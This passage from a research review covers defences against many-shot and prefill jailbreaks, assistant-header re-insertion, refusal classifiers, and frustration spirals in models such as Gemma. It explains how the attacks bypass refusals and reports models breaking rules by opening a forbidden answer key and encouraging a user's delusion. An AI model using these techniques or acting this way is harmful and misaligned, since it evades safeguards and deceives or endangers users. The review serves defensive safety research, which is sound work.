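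The effect of good examples also follows a power law. But after enough targeted training, adding good examples to the prompt no longer made good answers more likely, while bad examples still made bad answers more likely. This gives reason to doubt that a defender can offset an attacker's examples simply by adding safe ones.

### A warning or twenty refusals

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that change only the prompt. The first put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the attack. The second, the cautionary warning, put text before and after the attack, much like the self-reminder. In the opening paragraph, they told Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse, and they closed with the line "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles".

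Against an attack with 205 examples, the refusals lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning lowered it to 2%. The warning also did much better against attacks with fewer examples. But all the refusals came before the 205 bad answers, while part of the warning came after them, right before the reply. This difference in position may explain some of the gap, so the results don't show that explicit warnings work better than examples of refusals.

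The researchers did not measure how often the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests, leaving that to future work. They presented the result as a sign that some prompt-based defence can work, and it does not support a stronger claim. The test also used Claude 2.0, which is several generations old.

### One refusal at the end

An example of a refusal can work very well if it comes last. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend a model by adding one exchange after the attacker's final question. In it, a user asks how to bypass security checks, and the assistant declines and refers to security guidelines. They use the same exchange for every model and every attack.

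The researchers tested it against four attacks. Two used many-shot pressure, in a basic and a strengthened form. The other two spread the attack over a conversation, either by escalating gradually or by adapting to the model's replies. These are the success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, without and with the refused example:

| Model | Many-shot | Strengthened many-shot | Gradual escalation | Adaptive conversation |
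|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 68.0% → 4.5% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.8% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

The defence also held as the attack grew. With between 32 and 256 bad examples, the success rate stayed at or below about 4% for Llama and Qwen and 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without the defence, the two larger models reached only 10.7% and 12.1%, so there was less to prevent. (The lengths behind some of the undefended rates are uncertain. Chen and colleagues give 63.5% as Llama's rate with 32 examples in one place and with 64 in another, and 39.5% for Qwen has a similar problem.)

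Over-refusal hardly changed. On XSTest, Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless questions with the refused example and 9.0% without it, and Qwen's rate rose from 19.3% to 19.7%. On a second set of everyday questions, Qwen's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and long documents fell by less than a point.

The exchange worked best at the end of the prompt. The basic attack on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time when the exchange was at the start, 42.5% when it was among the bad examples and 4.2% when it was at the end. A competing defence that inserted ten refused examples into the prompt left the rate at 55.0%. This resembles the weak result Anil and colleagues got with 20 refusals at the start, and suggests that those refusals failed because of their position.

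Safety text may not always belong at the end. When Xie and colleagues used only one part of their reminder, the opening worked better than the closing. However, their attacks were single messages that assigned a persona, so the opening reminder was not followed by dozens of examples that could weaken its effect.

### Context as a temporary weight update

Chen and colleagues based their defence on a theory of why many-shot pressure works. To track how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B represent a harmful question, they first recorded activations for harmful and harmless questions with no examples before them, and reduced these to a plane that separates the two groups. Then they put between 1 and 16 bad examples before one harmful question and plotted its activations on the same plane.

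After one bad example, the model's representation of the harmful question was still among those of other harmful questions, and the model refused to answer. After 2, 4 and 8 examples, the representation moved step by step towards those of harmless questions, and after 16 it was on the harmless side. This drift is in how the model represents the question, whereas movement along the Assistant Axis concerns which character is answering. The comparison has no control with 16 harmless exchanges before the same question, so some of the movement could come from the longer, more repetitive context.

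To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues treat the bad examples as if the model were briefly fine-tuned on them. In fine-tuning, each example yields a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the example's answer becomes more likely. If g₁ to g_N are the gradients for N bad examples, the activations Z for question x become:

Z with the examples = Z computed with weights θ − (η ÷ N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

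Here θ stands for the real weights and η for the size of the step. For small changes, the activations should then move in proportion to the average gradient. A refused example would add a push in the opposite direction:

total shift ≈ shift from the bad examples + shift from the refusal

The theory builds on the proof in *Learning without training* that, for some networks, a change to the weights can reproduce a context's effect. The proof doesn't show that fine-tuning on harmful answers would produce the same change. Chen and colleagues define the two changes as equivalent in their first equation and then derive the direction of the drift from that definition, so the derivation cannot prove the equivalence.

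The step from weights to activations is also an approximation. It keeps only the first-order effect of the update, which is reasonable if the activations move only slightly, but in the experiment they moved far enough to cross from one group of questions to the other. The researchers acknowledge that the theory leaves out details of real models.

The second equation has a further problem if taken literally. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The refusal comes after the harmful question, so it cannot change how the model represents that question. It can change only the later activations, where the reply begins. The researchers did not plot activations with the refusal in place, which would have shown whether it moves them back.

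### Why one example might outweigh many

Even if context acts like fine-tuning, it is not obvious why one refusal should outweigh 256 harmful answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has a stronger effect because safety training has taught the model to respond to many different harmful requests with much the same refusal. A refused example would therefore shift the model strongly in one direction, while the harmful examples would shift it weakly in many different directions.

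They did not measure the strength of these pushes, and their position test counts against the explanation. If a refusal gave a concentrated push and the pushes simply added up, its position in the prompt would make no difference. But a refusal lowered the success rate by only 5.5 points when it was at the start of the prompt, compared with 59.3 points when it was at the end.

The theory also does not easily explain both effects of length. If the pushes from the bad examples add up, more examples should strengthen the attack, as they do without a defence, but enough of them should eventually overcome a single fixed refusal. If the pushes average out, as in the first equation, one refusal could withstand any number of bad examples, but adding similar bad examples should not strengthen the attack even without a defence.

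A modified version might do better. In fine-tuning, examples that the model rates as less likely produce larger gradients. A refusal is likely at the start of a conversation and very unlikely after a long run of compliant answers, so a model that updates as it reads would respond more strongly to a late refusal. This would fit the position test, but nobody has tested it on these prompts.

Simpler explanations are also possible. Models give extra weight to recent text, and the refusal is the last thing the model reads before it replies. The model might also be responding to the added question about security checks instead of the attacker's question. A judge would count another refusal as safe whichever question it answered. This could help explain why the success rate was exactly zero for both conversational attacks on all four models, even though the theory concerns many-shot pressure.

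Displacement can't be the full explanation, because the models answered mathematics and knowledge questions almost as well when the added exchange came after them. They could evidently still identify the question they were supposed to answer. A placebo exchange in the same position, with a harmless question and an ordinary answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

None of this affects the measured success rates, which are impressive for so small a change. A bigger practical concern is that the exchange is fixed and now public, so an attacker can write the final question knowing what text will follow it. Chen and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work.

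### Training against many-shot pressure

Fine-tuning may also work better than the 2024 results suggested. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others contained a long run of bad answers followed by a good one. In the second kind, they rewarded the model only for the good answer, so it learned not to continue the pattern of bad ones.

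They also assumed that whoever hosts the model strips user-supplied text of the special markers that separate user and assistant turns. An attacker can then imitate a conversation only with makeshift labels. Half of the attacks in the training data used such labels.

On one test set, 48 bad examples made the original model insult the user almost every time, and judge models rated 3% to 4% of its answers appropriate. After training, they rated 97% to 100% appropriate. On a set of harmful requests, the share rated appropriate rose from about 55% to 98%. The slope of the power law became flat or slightly favourable on three of the four test sets and remained mildly unfavourable on the fourth.

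This contradicts Anil and colleagues, who had found that training left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the makeshift labels in their training data, without which the model did not generalise beyond the attacks it was trained on. The lengths of the attacks may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 bad examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the type of attack, and tested on no more than 48. A delayed failure would appear on attacks longer than those used in training, which they did not test. They estimate that on the remaining test set, the attack would begin to work again at around 256 examples.

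The training made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests and didn't reduce its ability to learn a new task from examples, but it changed the model's style. In long harmless conversations from a public collection, judges preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20% of the time. The researchers also tried to counter the attack by adjusting the model's activations, but the adjustments were either too weak to help or strong enough to disrupt normal answers.

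Chen and colleagues compared their refused example with two other fine-tuning methods, both designed for attacks spread over several turns. With those methods, the basic many-shot attack succeeded against Llama 25% and 28% of the time, compared with 4.2% with the refused example. Training on the specific attack evidently matters. A developer can add a reminder without retraining the model, but training gives some protection even without a reminder.

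### After the model has complied

In the single-message attacks, the reminder was present from the model's first reply, so those tests measured prevention. The many-shot tests come closer to measuring restoration, because the final question follows dozens of harmful answers attributed to the assistant. Anil and colleagues still put the first half of their warning before those answers, while Chen and colleagues put their refusal only after them. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore the best evidence here that a late reminder can restore refusals under many-shot pressure. However, the attacker, not the model, had written the harmful answers, and the test ended with the model's next reply.

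A test by Xie and colleagues suggests that even one apparently compliant reply can weaken a reminder. They tried to make GPT-3.5 reveal people's email addresses. When a jailbreak came directly before the request, the reminder lowered the attack's success rate from 62.6% to 21.0%. In a second version, the attacker also inserted a reply in which the model seemed to accept its new role. The reminder then lowered the rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

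The second attack was stronger to begin with, which accounts for some of the difference. If the reminder had produced the same shift in log odds in both versions, it would have lowered the second rate to about 69%. The remaining gap fits the researchers' suggestion that the faked acceptance reduced the reminder's effect, although the two attacks may have differed in other ways.

Models do not seem to recover just because the user becomes less hostile. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, but the models' replies kept getting less safe. For one prompt, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46% at the eleventh turn to 28% much later. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. However, the simulated user may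 still have been pursuing the original harmful aim indirectly in some of the messages that a classifier rated safe, so the models were not necessarily giving unsafe replies to harmless questions.

That study tracked the decline without inserting a reminder. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning they have already begun. Neither study tests a reminder on a model that has already given harmful answers of its own.

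## Re-inserting the assistant marker after a harmful answer has begun

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) waited until a model was partway through a harmful answer, then inserted the few tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. These tokens contain no rules or warnings, but they often made the model refuse the request it had been carrying out. This is one of the clearest tests of restoration because the model had already started to misbehave before the intervention. However, it covers only refusal, and only in the first few words after the tokens were inserted.

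### Why refusals depend on the start of an answer

The assistant header is a short sequence that the software adds to the transcript just before each reply. In Llama 3.1, it consists of a marker that ends the user's turn, the word "assistant" between two more markers, and a blank line. Gemma's header uses the word "model" instead. The headers of Llama 2 and Ministral, a small model from Mistral, contain only a marker for the end of the user's instruction and don't name a role.

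During refusal training, the model repeatedly sees a harmful request, then the header, then a refusal, so its decision to refuse comes to depend heavily on this point in the text. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found this dependence in a range of models and linked it to their weakness against jailbreaks. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) had already concluded that safety training takes a shortcut, changing mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, report that models keep some of their earlier preferences at later positions because the safety training signal there is too weak.

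A prefill attack takes advantage of this. The attacker writes the opening of the answer, such as a cheerful agreement and a first heading, and the model continues from there, past the point where it would normally refuse. Prefill also has legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for controlling the output format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent software. The attack remains possible on any model with downloadable weights, because whoever runs the model controls the whole text.

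### How deep a prefill has to be

To test long prefills, Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave other models the first part of each answer, up to 2,500 tokens, and searched the next 50 tokens each model wrote for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

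On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a prefill of 25 tokens, or about one sentence, lowered refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly as the prefill got longer, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens.

Deep alignment trains a model to break off a harmful answer partway through, but it only moved the failure further into the answer. In the training data, the refusal comes somewhere in the first hundred tokens. Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained this way, refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but only 47% to 61% of the time after a 500-token prefill, depending on the set of requests. The protection was also fragile, as just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

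### Branching the answer and inserting the header

Zhang and colleagues' method checks the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. At each check, the software pauses the answer, copies the text so far and adds the assistant header to the copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and ends the answer. If not, the software deletes the copy and the model continues the original.

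Copying takes little computation because the software reuses the stored calculations for the earlier text, but writing 20 tokens at every check can increase the amount of text the model generates by up to a fifth. The operator also has to control the software, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the checks.

The researchers couldn't insert the header directly into Claude's answers, so they added a second assistant message after the harmful prefill. Claude doesn't accept empty messages, so this one contained the word "assistant". On AdvBench, Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token prefill. Across four sets of requests, its refusal rate stayed at 90% or above at every prefill length. Without the extra message, the rate fell to between 0% and 15% as the prefills grew longer.

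The model also saw an additional word as message content, so this wasn't quite the same intervention. A different word might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't try one. The workaround requires ending the request with an assistant message, so it won't work on Claude models that no longer support prefill.

### Reading the header's hidden state

A second variant of the method doesn't wait for the model to write a refusal. It reads the activations at one token of the inserted header, in one layer, and passes them to a linear classifier:

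probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers fitted w and b for each model using 600,000 snapshots of harmful and harmless answers, taken every 25 tokens. On new snapshots, the classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time. Classifiers that used the last token of the answer instead were consistently less accurate.

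If the classifier detects harm, the software ends the answer, even if the model would have continued. This variant is therefore a detector, and its success shows only that the model still represents the answer as harmful. Each check adds about 25 milliseconds, compared with nearly 500 for a separate safety model reading a 10,000-token answer.

A jailbroken GPT model wrote both the test prefills and the harmful answers used to fit the classifier, so the classifier might have learned only to recognise that model's writing. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, also tested this variant on harmful text from a modified Gemma 3 model. With the original classifiers, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B stayed at or below 2.5% after 500-token prefills, so the GPT model's writing style can't explain most of the result.

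### Results after a 500-token prefill

Zhang and colleagues compared both variants with deep alignment and with self-judging, which asks the model in ordinary words whether its previous answer was harmful. These are the refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B on four sets of harmful requests:

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
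| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Self-judging | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Header, model's reply | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header, classifier | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Assuming Gemma would refuse every request without a prefill, the recovery fraction for the header and the model's reply is about 0.91 on AdvBench and 0.79 on HEx-PHI. This comparison is cleaner than most because the continuations with and without the header follow the same harmful text.

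Self-judging worked better than reading the model's reply here, so the header isn't the only way to bring out the model's judgement. But self-judging was ineffective on models that reason at length before they answer, and it raised more false alarms. On XSTest's harmless questions, it flagged 20.6% of Gemma's answers, compared with 6.2% for the header with the model's reply and 0.4% for the classifier. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the header with the model's reply stopped at most 0.6% of answers.

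The XSTest figures count only answers that the checks flagged. Even without a defence, Gemma refused 14.0% of the questions, and re-insertion can't undo those refusals. With the header and the model's reply, the total refusal rate would therefore be between 14.0% and 20.2%.

Yang and colleagues found a much larger increase in over-refusal when they tested re-insertion on four small models, including the newer Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. Re-insertion lowered the success rate of attacks using 500-token prefills from 82–94% to 0–33%, as measured by a classifier that judged the content of the continuation, which is a better test than searching for refusal phrases. But the models refused 26–48% of XSTest questions with the defence, compared with 4–12% without it. A second judge model counted fewer refusals, 12–20% with the defence and 3–9% without it.

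Part of this over-refusal comes from the settings. Yang and colleagues checked harmless answers every 25 tokens, which created many chances for a false alarm, but inserted the header only once on harmful requests. They also used a broader list of refusal phrases for harmless answers than for harmful ones, and they were comparing re-insertion with their own method. Still, the two studies' results differ enough that an operator can't assume the original low over-refusal rate will carry over.

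### When the model has written the harmful text itself

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the bad part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues also used four kinds of jailbreak prompt that get the model to write it. One adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and the others reword the request until the model complies. The software checked each answer every 25 tokens. The attack success rates, averaged over the four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, were as follows:

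| Model | No defence | Self-judging | Header, model's reply | Header, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

These results are closer to a repair of the model's own failure, because the model had already begun a harmful answer after the first assistant header, and inserting a second header partway through often made it refuse. But the defence counted as successful if any check found a refusal, no matter how late, so the user might already have received some harmful text. Frequent checks also gave each answer several chances to produce a refusal phrase.

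The researchers conclude that re-insertion works better when the base model is better aligned. The table is consistent with this, as the models that best resisted the attacks without a defence also had the lowest attack success rates with the header. But as with the self-reminder, much of the difference comes from where each model started. The header with the model's reply lowered the five models' attack success rates by roughly similar amounts on the log-odds scale, between 2.6 and 3.7. Ministral's rate fell about as far as Llama 3.1's on that scale, but it started at 98% and was still 60% afterwards.

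The classifier, by contrast, stopped nearly all the attacks on Ministral, so the model's activations still differed between harmful and harmless answers even though it often gave harmful ones. A reminder may fail on such a model because the model hasn't learned to act on that difference.

### A reminder of the role or a return to the starting point?

One interpretation is that the header reminds the model that the speaker is the assistant, a character that refuses harmful requests. The other is that the header works because it returns the model to the position where refusals often began in training, not because it names the role.

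Zhang and colleagues compared different inserted tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal of harm, sometimes clearer than the end of the full header, which gives some support to the role interpretation. But other special tokens from the header, such as the one that ends a turn, also gave a far clearer signal than an ordinary line break. The experiment measured how accurately a classifier could detect harm, so it doesn't show which tokens would have made the model refuse.

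With re-insertion, the attack success rate was lowest on Llama 2 and highest on Ministral, and neither model's header contains a role word. Re-insertion can therefore work without naming the role, and the lack of a role word doesn't explain its failures. In experiments on small models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that restoring the internal state from the end of a prompt brought refusals back even when that prompt was harmless. Together, these results suggest that re-insertion more likely works by returning the model to a trained position, or simply by interrupting the harmful text, than by reminding the model of its role.

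Yang and colleagues' measurements help explain why re-inserting the assistant marker can work. They tracked two signals in the model's activations, one related to refusal and one to harm. Both weakened as the model read a harmful prefill, but only the refusal signal fell to the level of harmless conversations. The model had lost much of its tendency to refuse but still represented the text as harmful.

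This would also explain why the header can work deep into an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that activations at an inserted header separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers grew longer. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, more bad text makes an ordinary reminder less likely to succeed. At a new header, the same text also gives the model more evidence that it should refuse.

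Yang and colleagues tested whether interruption alone was enough by changing the activations without inserting any text. Their defence, J-Anchor, sets a target from the refusal and harm signals recorded at the original header, then adds back the difference whenever the refusal signal falls below that target. As a control, they applied the same rule along random directions. After 500-token prefills, J-Anchor reduced attack success on StrongREJECT to 0.3% or less in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. The random changes lowered it from 90.4% to 80.5% in Llama 3.1, but from 92.3% to 0.3% in Gemma 4. Almost any disturbance seems to stop the harmful continuation in Gemma 4, although a garbled answer would also count as safe.

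The effects of the role and the position are hard to separate because the default assistant speaks after the header in all these tests. An experimenter could assign a different character in the system prompt, let the model drift from it and then re-insert the header. If the header reminds the model of its current role, the assigned character should return. If it only brings back trained refusals, the model should refuse harmful requests without recovering the character's other habits. Inserting the header of a user's turn would be a useful control.

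### What happens after the refusal

Re-insertion ends the answer as soon as the model refuses. This shows that the model could still refuse at that point, but not that it would behave well for the rest of the conversation. The user can rephrase the request or ask the model to continue, and the transcript may contain both part of a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal might help with the next message, as the added example did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but the harmful text might have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues did not continue the conversations to find out.

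Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a restored tendency to refuse can fade even within one answer. In Qwen3.5 4B, at most 1% of attacks succeeded after 500-token prefills when J-Anchor corrected the activations throughout. When it corrected them only while the model read the attacker's text, 7% to 18% succeeded.

They also tested the same model in conversations of up to ten turns, in which the attacker escalated gradually and prefilled the first 500 tokens of the final answer. J-Anchor lowered attack success from 89% to 14%. However, once J-Anchor had detected a harmful request, it stayed active for the rest of the conversation, so the model never had to keep refusing without it.

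## Reminders and reassurance in emotional spirals

Re-inserting the assistant header interrupts a single harmful answer, but an emotional spiral builds over many turns, either in a model's own messages or in its exchanges with a troubled user. In this section, "distress" and "frustration" describe the text a model writes. Whether models feel anything is an open question, and the results below don't depend on the answer.

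### Frustration under repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models a task and then rejected every answer. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. The researchers falsely stated in the prompt that a solution existed, and after each attempt the user replied with something like "Still wrong. Think harder." Other conversations began with ordinary requests from a public collection of chats, or with easy questions such as what the capital of France is.

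The researchers tested nine models from seven families and collected 4,000 answers from each. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each answer and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress). One outburst in an otherwise calm answer was therefore enough for a high score. Only explicitly emotional language counted, so a long series of failed attempts could still score 0. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 answers, 78% of its scores were within one point of the originals.

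Over eight turns of impossible puzzles, the mean frustration score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of these conversations reached a score of 5 or more, which counted as high frustration. In the worst cases, the model stopped making sense and wrote about giving up, in capital letters and with rows of crying emojis. Google's Gemini models criticised themselves harshly but stayed coherent. In every other model family, fewer than 1% of conversations reached high frustration, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely expressed anything stronger than "ugh". Developers have since released successors to most of these models, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is today.

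Gemma seems to have acquired its tendency towards distress in fine-tuning. The researchers had versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after fine-tuning continue the same partly written answers. Before fine-tuning, the three models behaved much alike. Fine-tuning made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. When the opening was calm, 6% of the fine-tuned Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for the earlier version and none for the fine-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

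If distress under rejection is part of Gemma's trained default, reminding the model that it is an assistant may not help, because the role it returns to would include that distress. A useful reminder would have to describe a calmer character than the one training produced.

The problem affects behaviour as well as tone. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect in the same Gemma model in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, then gave the model opportunities to break rules. It broke them 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key.

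### The model's own replies as fuel

Soligo and colleagues ran two controls to find out what drives the rise. In one, they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Okay" or "Go on", and the mean score stayed at about 1.7 for the puzzles and 0.2 for ordinary requests, however many turns passed. The user therefore had to keep rejecting the answers to cause a spiral, because a long conversation about an unsolvable problem was not enough.

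In the other control, the rejections continued, but a note that the previous response had been omitted replaced each of the model's earlier replies. By the fifth turn, about 14% of answers to the puzzles were highly frustrated, compared with about 80% when the model could see its replies.

The difference in mean scores is smaller. With the replies hidden, the mean still rose from 1.7 to 3.4, a little over 40% of the rise in ordinary conversations. Many answers were probably somewhat frustrated but scored below the cutoff of 5. So rejection alone has an effect, and the model's earlier replies amplify it.

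Hiding a reply removes both its emotional language and its failed calculations, so this control can't show which matters more. Deleting only the emotional sentences could have separated the two.

A further test kept the content of the history but put it all into one user message, with the earlier replies quoted as ordinary text. The mean reached 5.7 by the eighth turn, about the same as in a normal conversation. The replies don't need to appear as the assistant's own turns to have their effect, so moving the old transcript into a quoted record would probably not stop a spiral.

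### Reassurance from the first message

The reassurance that Soligo and colleagues tested had two parts. Before the first task, they told the model, among other things, "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems." They then ended each rejection with encouragement, for instance that finding a solution and proving that none exists would both be "wins".

In three-turn conversations, reassurance lowered the mean score from 4.3 to 2. Still, 10.5% of answers were highly frustrated, a larger share than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families produced without reassurance.

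The recovery formula shows why the mean alone is misleading. If 1.7, the score with neutral messages, is the undisturbed level, the result is:

(2 − 4.3) ÷ (1.7 − 4.3) ≈ 0.88

By this rough estimate, which combines two separate tests, reassurance prevented nearly 90% of the added frustration on average, but about one answer in ten was still highly frustrated. Those answers matter more than the average to an operator who worries about a model abandoning a task or deleting files.

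The 0.88 also measures prevention, because the reassurance was present from the first message, before the model had failed at anything. The test doesn't show whether the same words would work on a model that was already writing in capitals.

The result also doesn't show that the calming words caused the effect. The encouragement changed the task too, by allowing the model to answer, correctly, that the puzzle was impossible. A model that can give that answer may have less to be frustrated about, whatever its supposed temperament. The researchers used the reassurance mainly to produce training data, and they didn't test its parts separately or compare it with a placebo.

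Permission to stop can be harmful when the task is solvable. In the experiment by Santana and Vico, a supportive message made a small model more likely to give up on a broken tool. Giving up was sensible because the tool could never work, but it would be a mistake if the failure were only temporary.

### A calming text after a distressing one

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing restoration, although with an old model and no real conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety in people. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. They call the result "anxiety" only as a metaphor.

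GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no other text in the prompt. When a first-person account of a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, preceded each item, the average rose to 67.8. When a relaxation exercise of about 300 words followed the account, the average fell to 44.4. The recovery fraction is therefore (44.4 − 67.8) ÷ (30.8 − 67.8), or about 0.63. Neutral text lowered the score less than any of the relaxation exercises did, so the calming content had some effect of its own.

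The wording made a large difference. An exercise ChatGPT had written for chatbots lowered the average to 35.6, while one about a winter landscape left it at 54. The military account was the hardest to counteract, with an average of 61.6 after relaxation.

This design favours the calming text, much as the coding sessions favoured the identity reminder. The model answers questions about whether it is calm right after reading a passage about being calm, so it may just be matching the latest text. The distressing text was also somebody else's story, so the model had no failures or outbursts of its own to continue. The study measured only questionnaire answers, so it can't show whether relaxation would improve the model's work.

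### Training on the calm answers

Soligo and colleagues then tried to make the calm manner permanent. They collected Gemma's answers to impossible puzzles given with the reassurance, kept only the conversations that scored 0 or 1 in every turn, and deleted the reassuring text. They paired these answers with 280 frustrated answers to the same questions and used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the calm answer in each pair.

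After one pass through the 280 pairs, the average share of highly frustrated answers fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training data contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to ordinary requests, harsher users and longer conversations. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall. Training the model to imitate 650 calm answers, without frustrated ones for contrast, didn't reduce its distress even on the puzzles.

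Such training might only teach a model to hide distressed language without removing its cause, so the researchers also looked for signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers. These signs were much weaker after training, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text.

The trained model was still bad at getting out of a spiral. The researchers took answers that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had several models continue them. The trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated 38% of the time, which was better than the original Gemma but about the same as the version from before fine-tuning. None of the models recovered consistently. The preference training mostly kept the model from entering a spiral, which reassurance had also done, but less reliably.

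### Taking the spiral out of view

The model's own distressed text seems to be a large part of the problem, both when earlier replies contribute to a spiral and when a trained model continues one. Removing that text may therefore help more than adding a reminder.

The evidence model of Bigelow and colleagues could explain this. Suppose, for illustration, that rejection alone puts the log odds of another distressed answer at −1 (a 27% probability), and that the language model's earlier outbursts add 4, raising the probability to 95%. A reassuring sentence that subtracts 2 would lower it only to 73%, whereas deleting the outbursts would return it to 27%.

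*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) makes the stronger theoretical argument that a user's corrections can slow drift but never reverse it unless somebody resets or clears the context. Otherwise, the uncorrected text stays in the context and can influence later replies.

That conclusion goes too far, at least for behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues ended their conversations with one neutral turn, and judged frustration fell almost to zero even though the whole spiral was still in the context. The model did continue to report more negative feelings on a questionnaire. Stopping the rejections may be enough to stop the outbursts. The harder case is when the pressure continues because the user needs a correct answer and the model still hasn't found one.

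Nobody has directly compared reassurance with hiding the replies. In tests by Soligo and colleagues, 10.5% of answers were highly frustrated with reassurance and about 14% with the replies hidden, but the reassured conversations were shorter, so neither method is clearly better. The researchers also hid the replies from the start rather than after a spiral had developed. A test of the hypothesis could let a spiral develop for five turns, copy the conversation and try a different repair in each copy: reassurance, a placebo message, hidden replies, or hidden replies with reassurance. The rejections would have to continue in every copy.

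After removal, a model may repeat failed attempts that it can no longer see. A summary that lists the attempts in neutral language might prevent this. The agents that Wan and colleagues studied did about as well with such a summary as without one, but they were not in distress, and even a neutral list of failures might worsen a spiral.

### When the user escalates too

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes "delusional spirals", in which a person's and a chatbot's worrying behaviour reinforce each other over time. In a simulated example from Lu and colleagues, a user became convinced that they had developed a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen3 32B called the user a pioneer, even after being told that the user's family was worried. With activation capping, the model didn't encourage the delusion.

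In an emotional spiral, a reminder to the model has to work against a user who keeps pushing. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of helping the model resist this pressure. Nine simulated users with unsupported beliefs each had three 12-turn conversations. One conversation included periodic grounding, one began with a safety persona that was set only once, and one had no intervention.

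*AI-induced psychosis*, a student poster by Chung, Liu and colleagues, used periodic reality checks as grounding and therapist-style guidelines in the system prompt as the persona.

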